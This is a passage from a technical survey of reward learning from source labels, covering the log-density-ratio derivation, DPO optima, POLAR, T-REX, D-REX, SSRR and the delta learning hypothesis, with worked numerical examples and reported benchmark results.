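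In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) label each clip with the policy that produced it, but they still use a judge's preference between the two clips in each pair. Suppose a skilled robot picks up a bolt and a clumsy one drops it. A learner that assumes the optimal policy produced both clips has to attribute the dropped bolt to chance, so it learns a false picture of how the environment behaves. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch.

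Their remedy is to score each step by the negative regret,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi^*}(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. This is the return that $\pi$ can expect after the action, minus the return that the optimal policy could expect from the same state. An earlier method, contrastive preference learning, used $Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ in place of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which treats the clumsy robot as if it would act perfectly from the next step on.

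Cho and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot tasks with four datasets each. A trained critic supplied the preferences instead of people. The method had a higher success rate than contrastive preference learning in 22 of the 24 combinations. In 14 of them, it beat a method that trains a separate reward function, while using about 6% as many parameters. They also replaced the true policies with the assumption that each clip came from a policy certain to take the observed actions. The method did only slightly worse when all the clips came from one policy, but much worse when the policies differed in skill.

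In that method, knowing the policy changes how the learner interprets a preference, and a clip from the worse policy can still be preferred. With source labels, the preference depends only on which policy produced each clip.

### The score behind the labels

A reward model can learn about replies from labels made without reading them, because some replies come from P more often than from Q, and the labels reflect this.

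Suppose a pair contains replies $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, and we don't know which policy wrote which. Either P wrote $y$ and Q wrote $y'$, which happens with probability $P(y \mid x)\,Q(y' \mid x)$, or P wrote $y'$ and Q wrote $y$, with probability $P(y' \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x)$. The reply from P is always the chosen one, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)\,Q(y' \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)\,Q(y' \mid x) + P(y' \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x)}.$$

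The odds that $y$ is the chosen reply are therefore $P(y \mid x)/Q(y \mid x)$ divided by $P(y' \mid x)/Q(y' \mid x)$. Taking logarithms turns this into a difference between two scores:

$$\Pr(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y) - s(x,y')\big), \qquad s(x,y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the log-density ratio as the score. Only differences in score matter, so a reward model trained on these labels learns this log-ratio up to an additive constant for each prompt. Stephan and colleagues derived this result and checked it in a simulation with 100 possible actions, where a reward function fitted to 100 million source-labelled pairs matched the predicted log-density ratio.

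Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. A is short and correct, B is long and correct, and C is wrong.

| Reply | Probability under Q | Probability under P | Score, $\log(P/Q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, correct) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B (long, correct) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| C (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |

If the engineer draws one reply from each policy, 30% of pairs contain the same reply twice and have no effect on the scores. The rest divide as follows.

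| Replies in the pair | First one chosen | Second one chosen | First one's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 20% of all pairs | 8% | 71% |
| A and C | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| B and C | 20% | 2% | 91% |

B beats A in 71% of their pairings, though both are correct, because P writes long answers more often than Q does. These pairings make up 40% of all pairs with two different replies, so a large part of the data reflects length rather than correctness.

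Reply A scores zero because both policies give it equally often, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The score doesn't mean the reply is mediocre, since a wrong reply that both policies gave equally often would also score zero.

In 6% of pairs, the label ranks the wrong reply above a correct one. The frequency of these pairs determines how far apart the scores are. If they were deleted as mistakes, C would never win, and the best-fitting gap between C and the other replies would be infinite. Because such pairs exist, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 80% of the labels on pairs with two different replies. A model that does better on its training data has memorised individual pairs.

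Labels are much easier to predict when replies are long. The average gap between the chosen and rejected scores is the KL divergence from P to Q plus the one from Q to P, which is 0.69 in the example. Both divergences add up over tokens, so if each token adds 0.02 to the average gap, 500-token replies have an average gap of 10. The lower-scoring reply is labeled as chosen in only about one in 22,000 pairs with a gap of that size. A reward model can then fit nearly every label by detecting any reliable difference between the policies, which leaves almost no pairs from which to estimate how large the scores should be.

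### Where the derivation is exact

The three odds in the example are consistent because B beats A at 2.5 to 1, A beats C at 4 to 1, and B beats C at $2.5 \times 4 = 10$ to 1. Source labels are always consistent in this way, but judges' preferences may not be. A group of judges might mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that, for arbitrary preferences, the optimum of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is unique but generally has no explicit formula.

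The derivation requires the engineer to draw the two replies independently. Dependence is harmless if it multiplies the probability of a pair by the same factor whichever reply came from P, because the factor then cancels from the odds. It doesn't cancel in the emoji example, where the model, when revising, often turns a reply with emojis into one without but rarely does the reverse. The log-density ratio then only approximates the score that best explains the labels.

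Both policies must also be able to produce the reply. If P sometimes produces a reply that Q never produces, the ratio is infinite. If neither policy produces it, the labels contain no direct information about it, and its score depends on how the reward model generalises.

### When the score is a reward

If P maximises a reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from Q, the score behind the source labels equals that reward divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to reconstruct the reward of a tuned language model, with a version of the loss that compares one tuned reply with several baseline replies.

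The labels alone can't determine $\beta$, because dividing both the reward and $\beta$ by ten would leave P, and therefore the labels, unchanged.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) points out that $\beta$ times a policy's log-density ratio is always a reward for which that policy is exactly optimal, but it may not be the reward used to train the policy.

If engineers had trained P from Q and rewarded only correctness, A and B would have the same reward, so the optimal policy would keep them in Q's ratio of two to one. If that policy gave C 10% of the time, it would give A 60% and B 30%, but P gives A 40% and B 50%. The reward may also have favoured length, training may have drifted towards long answers by accident, or P may be a model unrelated to Q. The source labels would be identical in all three cases.

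Sometimes there is no training reward to recover. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, P was whatever process produced the fine-tuning dataset, and it did not start from the model that supplied the rejected replies. The log-density ratio still measures how the dataset differs from the model, but calling it the writers' reward would require a separate argument.

We can test whether the log-density ratios of real models behave like rewards. Under the KL-penalised formula, the log-density ratio of a policy trained on a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of the ratios of policies trained on each reward separately. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one small model to solve mathematics problems correctly and another on the length of its replies. They combined the two models' log-density ratios without further training and compared the result with models trained directly on combinations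 of the rewards. After a correction for overall strength, the combination's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The better of the two original models differed from the directly trained model by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

The match was weaker for models trained with DPO on a fixed set of pairs. Combinations of those models usually recovered most of the gain in reward, but they were closer to the directly trained policy than the baseline was in only 13 of 32 cases. Combinations of models that had learned from their own replies under the same kinds of reward were closer in all 32. How a policy was trained therefore affects how well its log-density ratio can substitute for its reward.

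### What DPO learns from source labels

An engineer can train a reward model on source labels and then use reinforcement learning, or skip the reward model and use DPO. DPO scores a reply by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the baseline. On source labels, its loss is lowest when differences in this score equal differences in $\log(P/Q)$. Solving for the policy gives

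$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same formula without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes instead that the chosen and rejected replies are independent draws from two distributions, which by the argument above implies that the labels follow Bradley–Terry.

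That independence assumption suits source labels better than human judgements. Suppose a model writes X and Y equally often, and a judge prefers X in 80% of the pairs that contain both. Counting pairs of identical replies too, X makes up 65% of chosen replies and 35% of rejected ones. If we treat the chosen and rejected replies as independent draws, we infer that X beats Y at odds of about 3.4 to 1, but the judge's true odds are 4 to 1. With source labels, the engineer can make the draws independent by sampling the two policies separately.

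The table shows the ideal DPO policy for the three-reply example with Q as the baseline.

| $\beta$ | A (short, correct) | B (long, correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 35% | 22% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 75% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% | under 0.001% |

At $\beta = 1$, the factors of Q cancel and DPO returns P. At $\beta = 2$, it returns the geometric mean of the two policies, rescaled to sum to one. When $\beta$ is below 1, DPO extrapolates past P in the direction from Q to P.

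*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the odds for any pair at the DPO optimum as the baseline's odds times the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The baseline produces B half as often as A, and B is preferred over A at 2.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the extrapolated odds of B against A are $0.5 \times 2.5^2 \approx 3.1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are $0.5 \times 2.5^{10}$, or nearly 4,800 to 1.

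The share of correct replies rises from 60% under Q to 90% under P and almost 100% at $\beta = 0.1$. But the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ has also stopped giving short answers, which P gave 40% of the time, so whether it is an improvement depends on what the engineer wanted. Extrapolation amplifies every difference between P and Q, including differences that nobody meant to reward.

The choice of baseline matters as much as $\beta$. Engineers often fine-tune the baseline on the chosen replies before running DPO, which moves it towards P. If it reaches P, DPO with $\beta = 1$ produces a policy proportional to $P \times (P/Q)$. In the example, that policy chooses B 75% of the time, the same as DPO starting from Q with $\beta = 0.5$.

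Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, turn the formula around. They start from a target policy $\pi^*$, draw the chosen replies from the baseline, and ask where the rejected replies should come from. The answer is

$$Q(y \mid x) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y \mid x)^{\beta}},$$

a policy that differs from the baseline in the opposite direction to the target. In a synthetic test with known policies, DPO trained on such pairs converged to the target and came closer than four alternative losses. An engineer rarely knows the target policy in advance, so the formula is more useful for understanding a dataset than for building one.

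### Ideal and actual training

With $\beta = 1$ and Q as the baseline, DPO and supervised fine-tuning on P's replies would both return P in the ideal case. The rejected replies can still matter in practice, since training uses limited data and stops before the optimum. Chen and colleagues saw gains from source labels after supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping.

They also prove that their training reaches its global optimum only when the model matches the distribution of the dataset. The chosen and rejected replies then have the same distribution, so every log-density ratio is zero and the labels contain no signal. Whether repeated rounds lead there depends on $\beta$. If each round reached the ideal DPO policy, it would multiply the remaining log-density ratio between the model and the dataset by $1 - 1/\beta$, apart from a constant. This ratio would halve each round with $\beta = 2$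 and reach zero after one round with $\beta = 1$.

With $\beta = 0.1$ the difference would reverse and grow ninefold each round. If P is the dataset and Q the initial model in the three-reply example, the first round would make the model produce B almost every time. It would then produce C far less often than the dataset does, so a second ideal round would overcorrect and make it produce C, the wrong reply, almost every time. Real training avoids this overshoot because it takes a limited number of small steps.

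Other experiments also depart from the ideal formula. In theory, a lower $\beta$ should amplify the revised behaviour further. Stephan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ and trained for one pass over the data. When they tried 0.05, the model followed the feedback less well on relevant prompts and applied it more often to irrelevant ones. They needed a separate loss to keep the model's behaviour steady on irrelevant prompts, because source labels on relevant prompts don't directly constrain behaviour on the others.

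Engineers who can read both policies' probabilities can approximate the extrapolated policy without collecting labels. At each token, the method of Hamidieh and colleagues adds a multiple of the log-density ratio to the baseline's log-probabilities, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. For a single tuned policy, a multiple of $1/\beta$ corresponds to the DPO formula, but only approximately, because rescaling at every token differs from rescaling once over all complete replies.

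A reward model trained on source labels has a different weakness when it is used for reinforcement learning. It learned to distinguish P from Q, but the policy being trained soon resembles neither. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) warns that a discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can continue to reward cues that no longer distinguish the policy's replies from human ones. The paper's solution is to keep refitting the discriminator, as adversarial imitation does.

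### POLAR: learning whether two replies share a source

Each dataset described so far has one favoured policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method with no favoured policy. It trains a reward model on labels that show only whether two trajectories came from the same policy.

They assembled 184 policies, made up of 106 open language models and 78 checkpoints saved while training another one. For each prompt, usually the opening of an ordinary text, they picked two policies at random. One wrote two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the other wrote a single continuation, $b$. The reward model takes a prompt, a reference trajectory and a candidate trajectory, and returns a score. Pre-training minimises

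$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big)\big],$$

where $a_1$ is the reference. This is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the candidate from the reference's own policy always wins. Any policy can play either role, so the labels don't favour strong models over weak ones.

An ideal score therefore depends on the reference. Suppose the pool contains only P and Q from the three-reply example, and each is equally likely to write the reference. If the reference is B, the long correct reply, P probably wrote it, and B beats C in 68% of the pairs that contain both. If the reference is C, Q probably wrote it, and C beats B in 75% of such pairs. If the reference were wrong, the model would therefore favour a wrong answer after pre-training.

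The next stage adds human judgement. Dou and colleagues took 150,000 prompts, each with three replies that people had ranked from best to worst. They used the best reply as the reference and trained the model with the same form of loss to score the second-best reply above the worst. The rankings are ordinary preference labels, because they depend on what the annotators read.

Both stages improved the model's predictions of human preferences. When shown the best reply and made to choose between two others, the 1.8-billion-parameter version was right 66.3% of the time after pre-training alone and 74.0% after both stages, compared with 50% for random guessing. Recognising a shared source therefore helps to predict what people prefer, at least when the reference is a reply that people liked.

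### POLAR as a reward for reinforcement learning

Dou and colleagues then used POLAR to train language models. They paired 1.25 million prompts with references written by GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models. The model being trained replied to each prompt, and POLAR scored the reply against the reference.

Training with the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.36 to 56.33. The best competing reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, raised it only to 49.64. The smaller version of POLAR raised it to 52.71, although the two versions had predicted human preferences about equally well. Accuracy on preference pairs was therefore a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness in training.

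Dou and colleagues measured the effect of pre-training by training other reward models on the same human rankings without it. For this comparison, they used a different language model, InternLM3-8B, which scored 56.49 before reinforcement learning.

| Reward model's training | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings, no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Human rankings with a reference | 59.45 | 60.76 |
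| Pre-training, then human rankings with a reference | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Pre-training raised the larger reward model's result from 60.76 to 63.18, about a third of its total gain over the starting score. It accounted for about half of the smaller model's gain. Pre-training the larger model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours and used 3.6 trillion tokens, whereas fine-tuning took 16 GPUs for half an hour. No reward model was trained with the same amount of computation on a different objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the source labels and how much from the extra training.

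Using the reference answers to score the language model's own replies worked much better than training the model to copy them. Supervised fine-tuning of InternLM3-8B on the same references left its score at 56.44, slightly below where it started.

POLAR's scores still depend on how closely a reply resembles the reference. In one example, the prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference gives the right answer, three, in a single sentence. An identical reply scores 0.69, and a correct reply with slightly different wording scores −1.34. A correct reply that spells out the word and counts the letters scores −6.48. A reply that copies the reference's sentence but gives the number as two scores −9.52. The order is sensible, but the correct reply that counts the letters scores 7.17 points below the identical reply and only 3.04 points above the wrong one.

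POLAR also needs a reference for every prompt, so it takes more resources to use than a reward model that scores replies without one. Early experiments by Dou and colleagues suggest that a reference written for a different prompt can work if both prompts call for similar reasoning.

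## Choosing which policy to prefer: added noise and model size

Source labels can't show which of two policies is better, so researchers have to rank the policies another way. In robotics and games, they have made a policy worse on purpose by adding random actions. With language models, they have preferred a larger model's replies to a smaller model's.

### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

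Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal or nearly so. An agent trained on that reward usually performs about as well as the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX), which instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others. T-REX starts from trajectories ordered from worst to best. A network $\hat r$ gives each state a reward, and a trajectory's score is the sum of its states' rewards. The network learns from pairs of trajectories with the Bradley–Terry loss, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a new policy on $\hat r$.

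Suppose three demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, show a robot running 1, 2 and 3 metres in the same time. A reward for forward speed explains the ranking, and an agent that maximises it will try to run further than 3 metres. The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward.

Twelve ranked trajectories give only 66 pairs, so T-REX trains on thousands of short excerpts. In most of the Atari games, the excerpt from the better trajectory starts no earlier than the excerpt from the worse one. This favours rewards that grow as the game progresses.

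The demonstrations came from saved versions of a partly trained agent and, in the main tests, were ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled that demonstration's score on four. In Breakout, T-REX scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32, but in Hero it scored 0 against 13,235. The T-REX scores are averages for the best of three training runs.

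T-REX worked with imperfect rankings. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. It also outperformed the demonstrator on five of the eight games when the rankings came from paid online workers. The workers judged between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game.

Brown and colleagues also tried ranking the robot demonstrations by training time alone, treating later versions of the agent as better. On most tests, the resulting policies performed about as well as those trained on true rankings. This ranking is a set of source labels, but it requires saved versions of an improving agent, which a person's demonstrations rarely provide.

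### Ranking trajectories by added noise

A follow-up method removes the need for a ranking or a training history. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, call it disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX). It has five steps:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. This is behavioural cloning, the counterpart of supervised fine-tuning for robots and games.
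2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level $\varepsilon$, each action has probability $\varepsilon$ of being a random one instead of the clone's choice.
3. Prefer every trajectory from a lower noise level to every trajectory from a higher one.
4. Train a reward network on these preferences with the T-REX loss.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward.

For Atari games, the noise levels were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 trajectories at each. Step 3 produces source labels from a graded series of policies.

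An agent trained on the learned reward can outperform the demonstrator because noise exaggerates the demonstrator's faults. If a robot running the cloned policy stumbles occasionally, and stumbles more when noise is added, the reward network learns to penalise stumbling. An agent trained on that reward may then stumble less than the demonstrator did. The network can ignore features that are equally common at every noise level, because they don't help predict the ranking.

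If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each correct comparison also narrows the range of possible rewards by ruling out all the weights on one side of a plane. Brown and colleagues calculate that each random correct comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven remove about 99%. D-REX can't rely on that rate, because its comparisons between noise levels are not a random sample and some are wrong.

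### When more noise means worse behaviour

D-REX needs a clone that is clearly better than random play. A simple model shows why. Suppose each state has one best action out of $|A|$, and the clone picks it in a fraction $\beta$ of states. A random action is wrong with probability $(|A|-1)/|A|$, so the chance of a wrong action at noise level $\varepsilon$ is

$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)(1-\beta) + \varepsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

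The slope of this line is $\beta - 1/|A|$, so adding noise increases the error rate exactly when $\beta$ is above $1/|A|$, the success rate of choosing at random. With four actions and a clone that is right 70% of the time, the error rate rises from 30% without noise to 52.5% at half noise and 75% at full noise. If the clone were right only 20% of the time, its error rate would fall from 80% without noise to 75% at full noise, and D-REX would rank the trajectories backwards.

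When there are many actions, $p_\varepsilon$ is close to $1 - \beta(1-\varepsilon)$. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps is therefore about $T\big(1 - \beta(1-\varepsilon)\big)$, which rises from $T(1-\beta)$ to $T$ as $\varepsilon$ goes from 0 to 1. In long trajectories, the actual number of mistakes is usually close to this average, so trajectories from well-separated noise levels are rarely ranked in the wrong order.

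The model counts mistakes, but the ranking is supposed to reflect returns, and a wrong action may end a game or have no effect on the return. The model also assumes that the clone is equally accurate in every state, and it leaves out that one mistake can lead to others. Brown and colleagues therefore measured the effect of noise directly on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. On average, returns fell almost steadily as noise increased, until they reached the level of random play.

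Even a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the new agent will beat the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues prove that it will if

$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} > d + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return. On the right, $\delta$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and $d$ is the largest difference in any feature count between the new policy and the optimal one. The result assumes the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of only 0.01 per state adds 2 to the right side. The guarantee is easier to obtain with a poor demonstrator because the left side is larger.

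### How well D-REX worked

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, again counting only the best of three training runs. On Hopper it scored 2,072, against 1,168 for the best demonstration, although GAIL scored 2,700. On Half-Cheetah it scored 973, against 188 for the single demonstration.

Many Atari games reward a player for surviving longer, so a reward that simply favours long games might do well. Brown and colleagues tested this by training agents with a reward of 1 at every step.

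| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The survival reward alone beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so D-REX's success on those games is weaker evidence that it inferred the demonstrator's goal. D-REX's Q\*bert score also came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence because a player can survive indefinitely in both games by doing nothing, and the survival reward produced almost no points.

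With the noise ranking alone, the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it. To counter this, Brown and colleagues added four trajectories for each game in which the player does nothing, and ranked them below all the others. They based this ranking on their own knowledge that doing nothing is usually bad, and they note that it might be the best choice in very risky situations.

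### Fitting the noise-performance curve

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this does to the scores. Take three trajectories with increasing noise and scores $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and hold the first and last scores fixed. The part of the loss that depends on $r_2$ is

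$$-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \log \sigma(r_2 - r_3).$$

Raising $r_2$ reduces the second term and increases the first. The two effects balance when the gaps are equal, so $r_2 = (r_1 + r_3)/2$ whatever the noise levels are. The middle trajectory would get a score halfway between those for no noise and full noise whether it had 1% noise or 50%.

The 1% case exaggerates what happens in practice, because each noise level supplies many trajectories. Trajectories with no noise and with 1% noise look almost alike, so a reward network can't tell them apart and gives them similar scores. But the difference in scores between two noise levels then depends on how easily the network can distinguish them, which may not match the difference in return.

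Chen and colleagues measured the real relationship by adding noise to trained agents in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. Performance often stayed high at first, dropped sharply and then levelled off, and where the drop came depended on the task. An S-shaped curve fitted this pattern well:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0.$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level, $c$ and $y_0$ set the curve's height, $x_0$ sets the position of the drop, and $k$ sets its steepness. The average $R^2$, which equals 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for this curve and 0.812 under D-REX's assumption.

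Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), uses the curve as follows:

1. Run adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get an initial reward and policy. Add different amounts of noise to the policy and collect its trajectories.
2. Estimate each trajectory's return with the initial reward, and fit the S-shaped curve to these estimates.
3. Train a new reward network so that its total for each trajectory matches the height of the curve at that trajectory's noise level. Then train a policy on the new reward.

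The curve smooths out errors in the initial reward. SSRR no longer uses preference labels, since the network learns a target number for each trajectory. However, the height of the curve depends on a reward from adversarial IRL, so SSRR also relies on all of that method's assumptions.

The initial reward also has to work on noisy trajectories. AIRL's discriminator learns from the learner's current behaviour, so it may score unfamiliar, noisy behaviour inaccurately. Chen and colleagues therefore developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the learner during adversarial training and reweights its steps to correct for it.

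| Simulated robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR with Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Chen and colleagues report that SSRR's policies outperformed D-REX's by 87.5% on average over the three robots. Both the better trajectories and the curve contributed to this gain. They measured the correlation between each learned reward and the true one while varying how they generated the noisy trajectories. Fitting the curve made little difference when the trajectories came from D-REX's cloned policies: SSRR's correlations were 0.88, −0.05 and 0.65 on Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Ant, and D-REX's were 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62.

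With Noisy-AIRL data, SSRR's correlations rose to 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97. D-REX also improved greatly on Hopper, to 0.88, but dropped to 0.20 on Ant. Most of the improvement on Hopper came from the better data, while Ant required both the curve and the better data.

A physical robot arm also used the method to learn a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. It succeeded on 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for ordinary AIRL, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrations.

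### Preferring a larger language model

Developers often release language models in families of several sizes, and the larger ones usually perform better. A smaller model can therefore replace the noisy clone. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ordering could improve a student model that was already about as good as the larger of the two teachers. They hypothesized that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two replies even if neither is better than what the student could write.

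The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with eight billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The developers of Tülu 3 had trained this model further using 271,000 prompts, replies from many strong models, and GPT-4o as the judge. The judging alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept only the prompts. They always took the chosen reply from one small model and the rejected reply from the next smaller model in the same family. When a three-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen replies, generating the data took about 6% of the original computation.

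| Preference data for DPO | Preferred model's own average | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | | 63.0 |

The best size-ordered pairs slightly outperformed pairs built from stronger models and GPT-4o's judgements. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen 3B and 1.5B replies, it disagreed with about a fifth of the size labels, and its labels gave an average of 62.9. The recipe also raised the average of another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

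Qwen 3B's average score matched the student's, but it scored 63.1 on competition mathematics, compared with the student's 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on that test could therefore come from ordinary learning from a stronger teacher. That explanation is less likely for grade-school mathematics, where Llama 3B scored 75.7 and the student improved from 76.0 to 81.5 after training on the Llama pairs.

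In a controlled experiment without a stronger teacher, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own replies to those of a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and supervised fine-tuning on the 8B model's own replies lowered it to 62.7. The changes are small but in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

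### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning pulls the student towards the preferred teacher, so a weak teacher makes the student worse. DPO instead adjusts the student's own probabilities by the ratio between the two teachers' probabilities. In a preliminary test, Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed every reply written by a model about as good as the student or better. Fine-tuning the student, Llama-3.1-8B, on the chosen replies lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

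They found the same pattern with Tülu-3-8B-SFT and replies from Qwen models of different sizes. Supervised fine-tuning helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than the student, and stronger Qwen models helped more. DPO helped even with weaker models, and its best result with chosen replies from the 3B model beat supervised fine-tuning on replies from the 72B model. The comparison may overstate DPO's advantage, because the student had already been through supervised fine-tuning on replies from people and GPT-4o and had less to gain from more of it.

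### How large the gap should be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 possible pairs. Geng and colleagues trained a copy of the student on each pair, always labeling the larger model's replies as preferred. They measured the gaps between models by having GPT-4o score 10,000 replies from each on a scale from 1 to 5.

The student's performance improved with the average gap in score up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen replies mattered less, and once they were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. This helps explain why the Qwen 3B pairs could match the Tülu 3 data. Tülu 3's chosen replies were better, at 4.44 compared with 3.98, but both datasets had gaps beyond the point where the gains levelled off.

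Preferring Qwen 1.5B to 0.5B helped less than its gap would predict, probably because the 1.5B model was much worse than the student.

Training on two of the pairs, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. The larger model was still better on average, so the order wasn't obviously wrong. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected replies fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both teachers are much better than the student, because training then makes good replies less likely, whether chosen or rejected. They leave open what a pair needs besides a large enough gap between the models.

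### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. The correct label is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector of length 1. A model is another vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°.

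Let $\theta_0$ be the student, $\theta_c$ the preferred teacher and $\theta_r$ the rejected one, all scaled to length 1. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of their angles to $\theta^*$. The only assumption about the teachers' accuracy is that $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, so both teachers may be worse than the student.

For each input, training raises the student's probability of giving the preferred teacher's label and lowers its probability of giving the rejected teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the update points in the direction

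$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r.$$

The part of $v$ that lies along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however inaccurate both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and can push the student off course. The student improves at first exactly when

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,(e_0 \cdot e_v) > 0,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of $\theta_0$ and $v$ at right angles to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The second is the overlap between the student's errors and the direction in which the teachers' errors push it. A positive overlap makes the student's existing errors worse.

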